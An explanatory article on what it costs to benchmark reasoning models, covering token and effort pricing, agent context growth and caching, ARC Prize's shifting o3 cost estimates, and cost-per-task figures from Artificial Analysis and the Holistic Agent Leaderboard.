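# What it costs to evaluate reasoning models with large inference budgets

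## Why does a reasoning model cost so much more to test?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Many reasoning models can also work as agents, using tools such as a command line or a web browser over dozens or hundreds of steps. Reviewers (laboratory staff, government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and academic groups) test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading. A model's inference budget is the most computation it may use on a task, which reviewers measure in tokens, dollars or time. The budget hardly mattered for earlier language models because they gave short answers, and a whole benchmark might cost tens of dollars. A reasoning model can use thousands of times as much computation, which raises the cost and often changes the score.

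### Reasoning tokens and effort settings

Providers bill by the token, a unit of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. They charge one price for input, the text a model reads, and a higher price for output, the text it writes. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed its model GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Output costs more because a model has to generate it one token at a time, whereas chips can process a block of input in parallel.

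The chain of thought counts as output, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of November 2026, a response can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Customers cannot see these tokens but pay the output price for them. A sample bill in the June 2026 version of the guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the customer would pay for about seven times as many tokens as the 162 in the answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude customers also pay for the full reasoning, whether they choose to see a summary of it or nothing at all. A reviewer therefore can't estimate the bill from the length of the answers and has to read the token counts returned with each response.

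The length of the chain depends partly on the model's effort setting. OpenAI's levels go from "none" to "max", though few models accept all of them, and a separate "pro" mode does more work on each answer, all billed at the model's usual rates. Anthropic has five levels, from "low" to "max". No level fixes a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* guide describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the company calibrated the levels differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, so "high" produces a different amount of reasoning on each. There is also a hard cap, but it applies to one response at a time. If a model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer, so OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens of room at first.

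Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2 costs more at "max", the top effort setting, than one level down, often for only a small gain. It recommends "max" mainly for measuring the model's ceiling, but many reviewers want to know that ceiling. The benchmark scores on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, come from each model's highest available effort unless a note gives another level, so anyone checking them has to pay for the same level.

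### The cost formula

An evaluation consists of all attempts by one model on one benchmark under one stated protocol, where an attempt is one complete try at one task. Its cost is mostly multiplication:

```
cost = tasks × attempts per task
         × ( new input tokens    × input price
           + cached input tokens × cached-input price
           + output tokens       × output price )
       + grading
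       + computers on which the tasks run
```

The token counts are averages per attempt. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and bills at a discount when the model reads it again. It matters mostly for agents. Grading is nearly free when a program compares a number with the right answer. When a second model grades the work, its tokens must be paid for too, and human experts cost far more than either a program or a model.

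Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions, each 1,000 tokens long including its instructions, at the GPT-6 Astra prices above. A program does the grading. (OpenAI does not let customers switch that model's reasoning off, so the first row stands for an older kind of model at the same prices.)

| | Output tokens per attempt | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
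| Short direct answer | 200 | 1 | $0.02 | $2 |
| Long chain of thought | 20,000 | 1 | $1.01 | $101 |
| Long chains, many attempts | 20,000 | 100 | $1.01 | $10,100 |

A question costs a cent and a short answer costs another cent, but output with a long chain of reasoning costs a dollar. Repeating each task 100 times multiplies these costs by 100. Reviewers repeat tasks to shrink their error bars or to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Caching the questions would save less than $90 of the $10,100 total, because nearly all of the money goes on output.

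### Why an agent's input grows

For agents, input becomes a large cost as well. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, sends it a request, carries out whatever action the model writes (running a test, say), adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. Each such round is a turn. At turn 50 the model reads everything from turns 1 to 49 again. If the opening instructions take S tokens and every turn adds d tokens, then over T turns the model reads

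```
total input = T × S + d × T × (T − 1) / 2
```

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns and soon exceeds the first. Suppose S is 10,000 and d is 1,000. A run of 100 turns then uses 5.95 million input tokens in total, though the history at the last turn is only 109,000 tokens long. A run of 200 turns uses 21.9 million, 3.7 times as many.

Caching makes the repetition cheaper because the provider keeps the results of processing the history and processes only what is new at the next turn. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $1 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra's cached input, a tenth of the ordinary input price, and $12.50 per million for tokens it wrote into the cache. If the model writes half of the 1,000 tokens that each turn adds, the 100-turn attempt costs $62 without caching and about $9.70 with it: $5.84 for cached reads, $1.36 for new input and $2.50 for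 output. The cost of cached reads still grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, reaching about $21.70 at 200 turns.

Real runs show a similar pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents used more than a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, and input drove the cost even with caching on. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest dollar item in every phase, although Anthropic charged 50 times as much for an output token as for a cached one ($15 against $0.30 per million). That result depends on the prices. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide listed Claude Fable 5.2's cached price as $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of its $8 input price, and its output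 price as $40. At those rates the 100-turn attempt costs $4.26, and output is the largest part.

In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) simulated the cache for 600 published runs of coding agents. The cache supplied 98.6% of input tokens, and an estimate that ignored caching and charged the full input price for every token was about seven times too high. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of the tools' results explained only 4%. Part of that result follows from the arithmetic above, and Kumar and Pandey note that they have not shown that agents could do the same work in fewer turns.

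Their simulation assumes nearly ideal caching. Anthropic's cache expires by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, so it can expire during a slow test run. Changing the effort setting mid-conversation can also invalidate it. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a paper from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured more than 500 web-research sessions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that caching cut API costs by 41–80%, compared with about 86% for the simulated sevenfold reduction. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests treating the simulated figure as an upper bound.

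Reasoning tokens can also be billed as input. Kumar and Pandey assume that these tokens drop out of the history after each turn, which was OpenAI's default between conversation turns until GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's recent models keep earlier reasoning in the history by default, so the reviewer pays for each reasoning token once as output and again as input on every later turn, mostly at the cached rate.

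An agent also needs a machine to work on. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications, and in five of them the tools and their environments took at least as much of the running time as the model. The sandbox for a single session, the isolated computer in which the agent acts, used up to 28 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI charges $0.48 per 20 minutes for a sandbox with 16 gigabytes and $1.92 for one with 64. A session that needed 28 gigabytes would need the larger size. An hour of that costs $5.76, more than half the $9.70 token bill in the example.

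### Three costs of the same run

All the figures so far are retail API prices, which a developer charges outsiders to use its model over the internet. The retail price of a run can differ greatly from what the run costs the developer, and both can be a poor guide to how much computation it uses.

Engineers usually estimate computation at about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter for every token the model generates. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those used for a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate a chain of 20,000 tokens, and about 4 × 10¹⁹ to generate the 200 million output tokens behind the $10,100 evaluation. The estimate is too low for agents because it ignores the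 extra work of relating each new token to a long history.

Retail prices can change even when the amount of computation stays about the same. In September 2026, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at the standard rate, $25 for batched requests, and $100 in a fast mode. Comparing evaluation costs in dollars therefore requires knowing the date and pricing terms for each. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmarking costs, argues for publishing the computational resources that evaluations use, because it is otherwise hard to tell which performance gains come from better methods and which from more computing.

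A developer that tests its own model pays for chips, power and staff but no profit margin, and public price lists don't show how large that margin is. Testing can still be expensive for the developer because it uses chips that other teams want for training or for paying customers. If those chips would otherwise have served customers at full price, the developer gives up about as much revenue as an outside reviewer would have paid, but if they would have been idle, the run costs little beyond the electricity. Most cases presumably fall in between, and an outsider has no good way to tell where.

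### The o1 bill of 2025

In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, paid $2,767 to run OpenAI's reasoning model o1 through seven popular benchmarks. The same tests cost $109 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without explicit reasoning. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o around 5.5 million.

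The o1 bill was 25 times the GPT-4o bill, but o1 wrote only about eight times as many tokens. The rest of the gap comes from o1's higher prices. At the list price of $60 per million, o1's 44 million output tokens cost $2,640, or 95% of its bill. GPT-4o's output cost $10 or $15 per million, depending on the version. When each total bill is divided by the number of output tokens, Artificial Analysis paid about $63 per million for o1 and $20 for GPT-4o.

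The two factors can diverge widely in other models on the list. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini cost $141 to test, not much more than GPT-4o, and o3-mini at high effort cost $345. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could run with or without extended reasoning, cost $1,485, against $81 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output tokens by 10 to 20 in the group's own benchmark runs. The increase was larger for Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks* reports that running it with reasoning cost Artificial Analysis 150 times as much as running Flash 2.0, because it used 17 times as many tokens and Google charged almost nine times as much for each ($3.50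 per million output tokens instead of $0.40).

Models that produced longer chains of reasoning did not reliably give better answers than other models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

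Reasoning models also take longer to respond. In a 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, a speaker from Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-4.1, which has no explicit reasoning, took a median of 4.7 seconds to give a full response, while the reasoning model o4-mini took more than 40 seconds at high effort. By the time of the o1 comparison, the company had spent around $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, or about $433 each, and around $2,400 testing more than 80 others, or less than $30 each.

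## How could one test of OpenAI's o3 be priced at $3,000, $30,000 and $4,560 per task?

Testing o1 on seven benchmarks cost $2,767, while testing a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on 100 puzzles cost $456,000 by the latest estimate. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that ran the o3 test in December 2024, published the scores and token counts, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The estimate started at about $3,000 per puzzle, rose to about $30,000 and then fell to $4,560, although the test was run only once and its token count stayed the same.

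The foundation maintains a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

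### Six attempts per puzzle, then 1,024

ARC Prize tested the preview on 400 public puzzles and on 100 "semi-private" ones, which it uses to check whether a system has overfitted to the published puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, it ran each set twice, once with 6 attempts per puzzle and once with 1,024. The last column below is the token count divided by the number of attempts.

| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Tokens per attempt |
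|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

On the semi-private puzzles, the preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the larger run cost more almost entirely because it made 171 times as many attempts. The time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many attempts must have run in parallel. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calculated that in the larger run the preview wrote about 43 million words on each puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Ord (2025) added that his ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

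The system also had to turn 1,024 attempts into an answer, and it is unclear how. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged them. The two runs can't show whether fewer, longer attempts would have done as well for the same money.

The extra attempts raised the semi-private score by 11.8 percentage points, with each point equal to one of the 100 puzzles. At ARC Prize's current price of $80 per million tokens, the smaller run cost $2,680, or about $35 per point. The larger run cost $453,320 more, or about $38,400 per additional point. Each additional point would cost about $28,800 at ARC Prize's first price and $288,000 at its second. At all three prices, an additional point cost about 1,100 times as much as an average point in the smaller run.

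### Three prices for the same tokens

The o3 preview was not on sale, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from another model's price, evidently o1's at first. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles. Dividing that by 111 million tokens gives about $60 per million, which was o1's output price.

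ARC Prize initially withheld the cost of the larger runs because OpenAI had not settled the pricing, so others estimated it. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172, ARC Prize's figure for the extra computation, and got $1,148,444 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $2,870 each. Applying o1's price to the 5.7 billion tokens of the semi-private run gives $3,420 per puzzle. Either result is consistent with the rounded $3,000 that Ord and the press later quoted.

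In March 2025 OpenAI began selling o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation, through its API. Its output price was $600 per million tokens, ten times o1's (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI platform*). According to Ord, the ARC Prize team saw that its estimate for o3 was a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. On 24 March the team switched to o1-pro's price until OpenAI set one for o3. This raised the estimate for the smaller run from $20 to about $200 per puzzle and the estimate for the larger run to $34,200, which Tom's Guide rounded down in its headline, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

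OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 at $80 per million output tokens (*O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, 2025). On 10 December 2025, ARC Prize adopted this price for the preview, and its table now lists the larger semi-private run at $456,000. The next table applies each price to the two semi-private runs, charging every token at the output rate. The last two rows use prices that ARC Prize has not applied to the preview.

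| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | 6 attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 | $3,420,000 |
| o3-pro (June 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 |
| Released o3 (June 2025) | $8 | $2.68 | $456 | $45,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $40 | $13 | $2,280 | $228,000 |

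The GPT-6.2 Astra price comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The highest estimate in the table is 75 times the lowest, although both are for the same computation.

None of these prices is clearly right. OpenAI said in its announcement that o3-pro uses "even more compute" than o3, and it charged ten times as much per token. If some of that compute goes to parallel attempts that don't appear in the billed token count, then applying o3-pro's price to the preview counts parallel attempts twice, because the 5.7 billion tokens already include all 1,024 attempts. That would favor the ordinary o3 price. But that price fell by 80% in June 2025, from $40 to $8, when OpenAI made its serving software more efficient, so using it still leaves a fivefold range.

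The price also affected what people concluded about the model. On the original chart, o3 seemed to break the trend of the o1 models by scoring higher for the money. After the March repricing, Ord found it "barely above the o1 trend" and thought its training could explain the remaining difference, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. ARC Prize's current figures use the o3-pro price, which is only a third higher than o1's, so they put the preview almost back where it started on the chart. Ord's point about training does not depend on the price, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the results.

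### Two odd rows in the table

ARC Prize's table still contains a figure at the old price. It lists the smaller run on the public puzzles at $66,772 ($167 per puzzle), which is ten times the original $6,677 and works out to about $600 per million tokens. ARC Prize apparently updated the other three rows in December 2025 and missed this one. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle.

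The row below it does use the new price, since 9.5 billion tokens at $80 per million come to $760,000. The two rows therefore make the larger public run look 11 times as expensive as the smaller one, though it used 86 times as many tokens.

The 9.5 billion tokens are hard to explain. If each of the 1,024 attempts had been as long as those in the smaller public run, the total would have been about 19 billion. The preview may have made fewer attempts on some puzzles, or the count may be incomplete, but ARC Prize gives no reason. Willison's estimate of $1.15 million also used o1's price, but it assumed the usual "172 times the compute", so it is twice the $570,000 that the reported tokens would cost.

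### The o3 that customers could buy

OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025 did not settle the price, because the released model differed from the preview that ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The released o3 could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products but had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. It also offered less computation per task than the preview had used.

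On the semi-private puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, compared with 75.7% for the preview's smaller run. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. The score is about 30% if missing answers count as wrong, as they do for incomplete runs on the leaderboard, but the true figure could be anywhere above that. Reviewers therefore could not repeat the December test on the released model, and its price is a poor guide to what the preview would have cost.

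Paying people to solve the puzzles was much cheaper. ARC Prize had paid them roughly $5 per puzzle, so all 100 would have cost about $500. Even the smaller o3 run cost four to five times that at o1 and o3-pro prices, and the larger run cost about 900 times that at the current estimate.

### Cost as part of the score

After the o3 test, ARC Prize required anyone reporting a score to report efficiency too, and chose cost as the first measure. Its leaderboard now plots score against cost per task, with a line joining the points for one model at different effort settings. If the prices are comparable, readers can see whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger budget. Some costs are still based on another model's price, though they are labelled as estimates. In September 2026, the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentioned one estimate that used o1-pro's price and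 others that used the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a model that had yet to be released.

ARC Prize also has a $10,000 spending limit, announced before the o3 test. It accepted the preview's smaller run for the public leaderboard because that run cost less than the limit. The leaderboard likewise lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes. Ord, however, read the limit as $10,000 per task, and thought this was why the larger run disappeared from the chart after the March repricing.

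Under either reading, whether o3 met the limit depended on which model's price was used. If the limit applies to a whole run, the smaller run meets it at o1's price ($2,010), exceeds it at o1-pro's ($20,100) and meets it again at o3-pro's ($2,680). If it applies to each task, the same is true of the larger run, at $3,420, $34,200 and $4,560 per task. The whole-run reading is hard to defend, because ARC Prize has since published runs costing several times $10,000 and said it would put such results on the leaderboard.

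### Scores and costs in late 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* list as of 20 November 2026. That list doesn't include costs, so those in the last column come from ARC Prize's reports on individual models.

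| Benchmark | Highest score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% (GPT-6.2 and several others) | $0.02 per puzzle for a score of 89.0% (DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | $0.04 per puzzle for a score of 61.4% (same model) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (GPT-6.2) | $18,817 per run for a score of 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, beat the preview's 2024 score of 87.5% for two cents per puzzle. That is about $2 for 100 puzzles, roughly 1/200,000 of the $456,000 cost 19 months earlier. At low effort, the model scored 84%, well above the preview's smaller run.

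Falling token prices explain only part of the difference. The preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle. At two cents per puzzle, that would be about $0.00035 per million tokens, far less than any provider charges, so the newer model must have needed far fewer tokens. It may also have had more help from its training data. ARC-AGI-1's format dates from 2019 and many of its puzzles are public, so ARC Prize already thought in April 2025 that the released o3 had probably been indirectly exposed to some of them.

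Contestants in the foundation's annual competition also get high scores on ARC-AGI-2 with little computation. According to the ARC Prize leaderboard notes in June 2026, they could spend at most $50 on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours. The winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The spending limit covers only the final run. Frieder's system also depended on earlier work that the limit excludes, which was compressing an open model to fit the hardware and training it further on recorded runs.

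ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive because the model plays as an agent, over many turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve runs of that model, at six effort settings in each of two scaffolds. The cheapest run cost $17,332 for the whole set of games, and the most expensive cost $49,791. People received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. The money spent on Astra's cheapest run would have paid people for about 975 completed games. The human cost also depends on what is counted, as ARC Prize calculated that the electricity a player's brain would use comes to 0.067 cents per game.

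The scaffold greatly affected both score and cost. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 in the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% for $17,332 in the other scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. On the games that Astra solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also comes from the second scaffold. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

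Higher effort also made these runs cheaper. In the second scaffold, the cost fell steadily from $23,457 at the lowest setting to $17,332 at the highest, and in the standard scaffold the highest setting was also the cheapest. This is probably because a model that reasons longer before each move needs fewer moves, and so processes its history less often. Like the o3 figures, these totals will soon be out of date. By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and had cut the price of cached input, which matters most in long games, by 60%.

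## What does it cost to run a set of benchmarks today, and can the bill be predicted?

Nobody could be sure what the o3 preview cost because OpenAI had not put it on sale. Current models have public prices, but a reviewer still can't calculate the bill in advance because the number of tokens is unknown until the model has run. Artificial Analysis runs hundreds of models through a common set of benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, and publishes each model's actual average cost per task. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that average was $26.54 for Fable 5.2 at its top effort setting in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored ten points lower, averaged $1.27 per task in late October.

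### Cost per task in 2026

Version 5 of the index, released on 27 October 2026, combines nine benchmarks. They range from a set of 3,000 factual questions to AA-Briefcase, which has 91 assignments from simulated business projects in which an agent can take up to 500 turns. Artificial Analysis repeats the tasks in some benchmarks three or five times, so the 5,156 tasks take 6,252 attempts.

The published cost per task is a weighted average. For each benchmark, the company divides the model's token bill by the number of tasks, then weights the result by that benchmark's share of the index score. AA-Briefcase has fewer than 2% of the tasks but a 15% weight, so long agentic tasks count for much more in the average than they would if all tasks were weighted equally.

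The table lists some of the figures that Artificial Analysis published during 2026. Costs from different versions of the index are not comparable.

| Date | Index version | Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $3.25 |
| 16 June | v4.1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 |
| 16 June | v4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 |
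| 1 September | v4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 66 | $3.76 |
| 1 September | v4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 65 | $2.72 |
| 9 September | v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 |
| 9 September | v4.3 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
| 27 October | v5 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
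| 27 October | v5 | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 49 | $13.04 |
| November | v5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a task cost about 80 times as much with Claude Fable 5 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that scored 16 points lower. Costs also vary widely among models with similar scores. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared ten of the highest-scoring models and found costs from $0.96 per task for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1.

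The effort setting can change the bill as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 at all five settings in September. Output ranged from 13.1 million tokens at low effort to 143.7 million at max, and scores ranged from 58 to 66. Going from xhigh to max added $1.04 per task and raised the score by one point. A published cost is therefore of little use to a reviewer without the effort setting.

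A week later, the company compared Fable 5.1 with the newly released GPT-6 Astra on a revised index. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two had the same score at max effort, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. List prices could not have predicted this, since the two models had the same input and output prices and Fable's cached input was cheaper, at $0.25 against $1 per million tokens. Astra cost less because it wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable wrote 78,000. Astra also finished one of the agentic benchmarks in 24 turns on average, compared with 60 for Fable.

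Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and cut the input and output prices by 20%, to $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The cost per task at max effort still doubled, from $13.04 to $26.54, while the score rose from 49 to 65. Because each token cost 20% less, the model must have used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The index moved from v5 to v5.0.1 in the meantime, but that probably explains little of the increase, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same score and cost for GPT-6 Astra as in October.

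OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week after Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of what GPT-6 Astra cost. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

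### Why one model has several published costs

Between 1 September and 27 October, the published cost of Fable 5.1 at max effort rose from $3.76 to $7.63 and then to $13.04, while its score fell from 66 to 53 and then to 49. Artificial Analysis had changed the test three times because the best models were getting close to the maximum score on some of its benchmarks. Anthropic's input and output prices had stayed the same.

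On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and added AA-Briefcase and a benchmark on long professional documents. Three days later it added an office automation benchmark and a harder version of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a command line. Version 5 then added new agentic tests of coding and science.

A single benchmark can add a lot to the average cost per task. In July, AA-Briefcase cost $22.30 per task for Fable 5 and $17.79 for Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). At its 15% weight in version 5, it would add $3.35 to Fable 5's average, which is more than the model's entire cost per task of $3.14 on the index of 1 September.

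Costs differ by smaller amounts even when the benchmarks stay the same. Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in mid-June and $2.75 in mid-July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with newer models. The figure possibly changed because Artificial Analysis combines the token counts from its test with live measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache, so a published cost can change without a new run. At the end of July, the company also revised its cost-per-task calculation, which raised the estimates slightly.

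Sometimes two costs reported for one model differ because they are for different effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $10.85 per task in its summary, while the October announcement gave $13.04 for the same version of the index. The summary shows the setting with the highest score, which for Fable 5.1 was xhigh, with 50 compared with 49 for max. The same page puts low effort at $4.47 and the most expensive setting at 2.9 times that, or about $13, which matches the announcement.

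The total for a full run can go out of date just as quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a total of $9,940 from Artificial Analysis' charts, including about $2,200 for one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. That total probably leaves out the discount for cached input, because Artificial Analysis only began reporting cached tokens and their effect on cost on 16 June, a week after the launch. It also upgraded three benchmarks and dropped a fourth that day, so the $9,940 is not comparable with later totals.

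### From cost per task to the whole bill

A reviewer who wants to repeat the test needs to know the total cost, but multiplying the cost per task by the number of tasks overstates it. For Fable 5.2, $26.54 times 5,156 is about $137,000. This is too high because the average gives extra weight to the long tasks, and more than half of the tasks are factual questions that cost far less.

Token counts give a better estimate. In its full run at max effort, Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens. The output cost $11,000 at list price. If all the input had come from the cache at $0.20 per million tokens, it would have cost $5,660, bringing the total to about $16,700. If 5% of the input had not come from the cache, that 5% would have cost slightly more than all the output, and the total would have been about $27,700. These estimates leave out the premium for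 writing to the cache.

GPT-6 Astra used far fewer input tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens at max effort, which would cost at least $4,400. The same tokens would cost at least $2,840 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. That is a reasonable first guess for the newer model's bill. For Fable 5.2, the same method would have predicted a bill about 20% lower, but the cost per task actually doubled.

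These totals cover only the tokens of the model being tested, since Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task from that model's input, cache, reasoning and answer tokens. The cost per task apparently excludes the other models the company uses as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort for some of the AA-Briefcase grading, and the rented sandboxes where it runs its agentic benchmarks.

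### How the scaffold changes an agent's bill

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests agents on nine benchmarks and publishes what each run costs. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models, an average of $1.84 per attempt, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs, or about $190 per run of a whole benchmark.

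The cost of a run varies enormously around these averages. The next table gives the cheapest and most expensive run on seven of the benchmarks, as of April 2026. Each run covers a whole benchmark, but the runs differ in model, scaffold and token budget.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Cheapest run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific programming | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $0.31 | $180 |
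| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | $2 | $510 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | General assistance | $7.80 | $2,829 |

The GAIA run cost $2,829 before any caching discount. It used OpenAI's o3 at medium effort and scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686.

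Part of this range comes from model prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10, so the same number of input tokens could cost 150 times as much with Opus. The scaffold can change the bill even with the same model, because it controls how much of a web page or file the model receives, how much history is sent back, and when the run stops. It also determines whether the start of each request stays identical from turn to turn, which caching requires.

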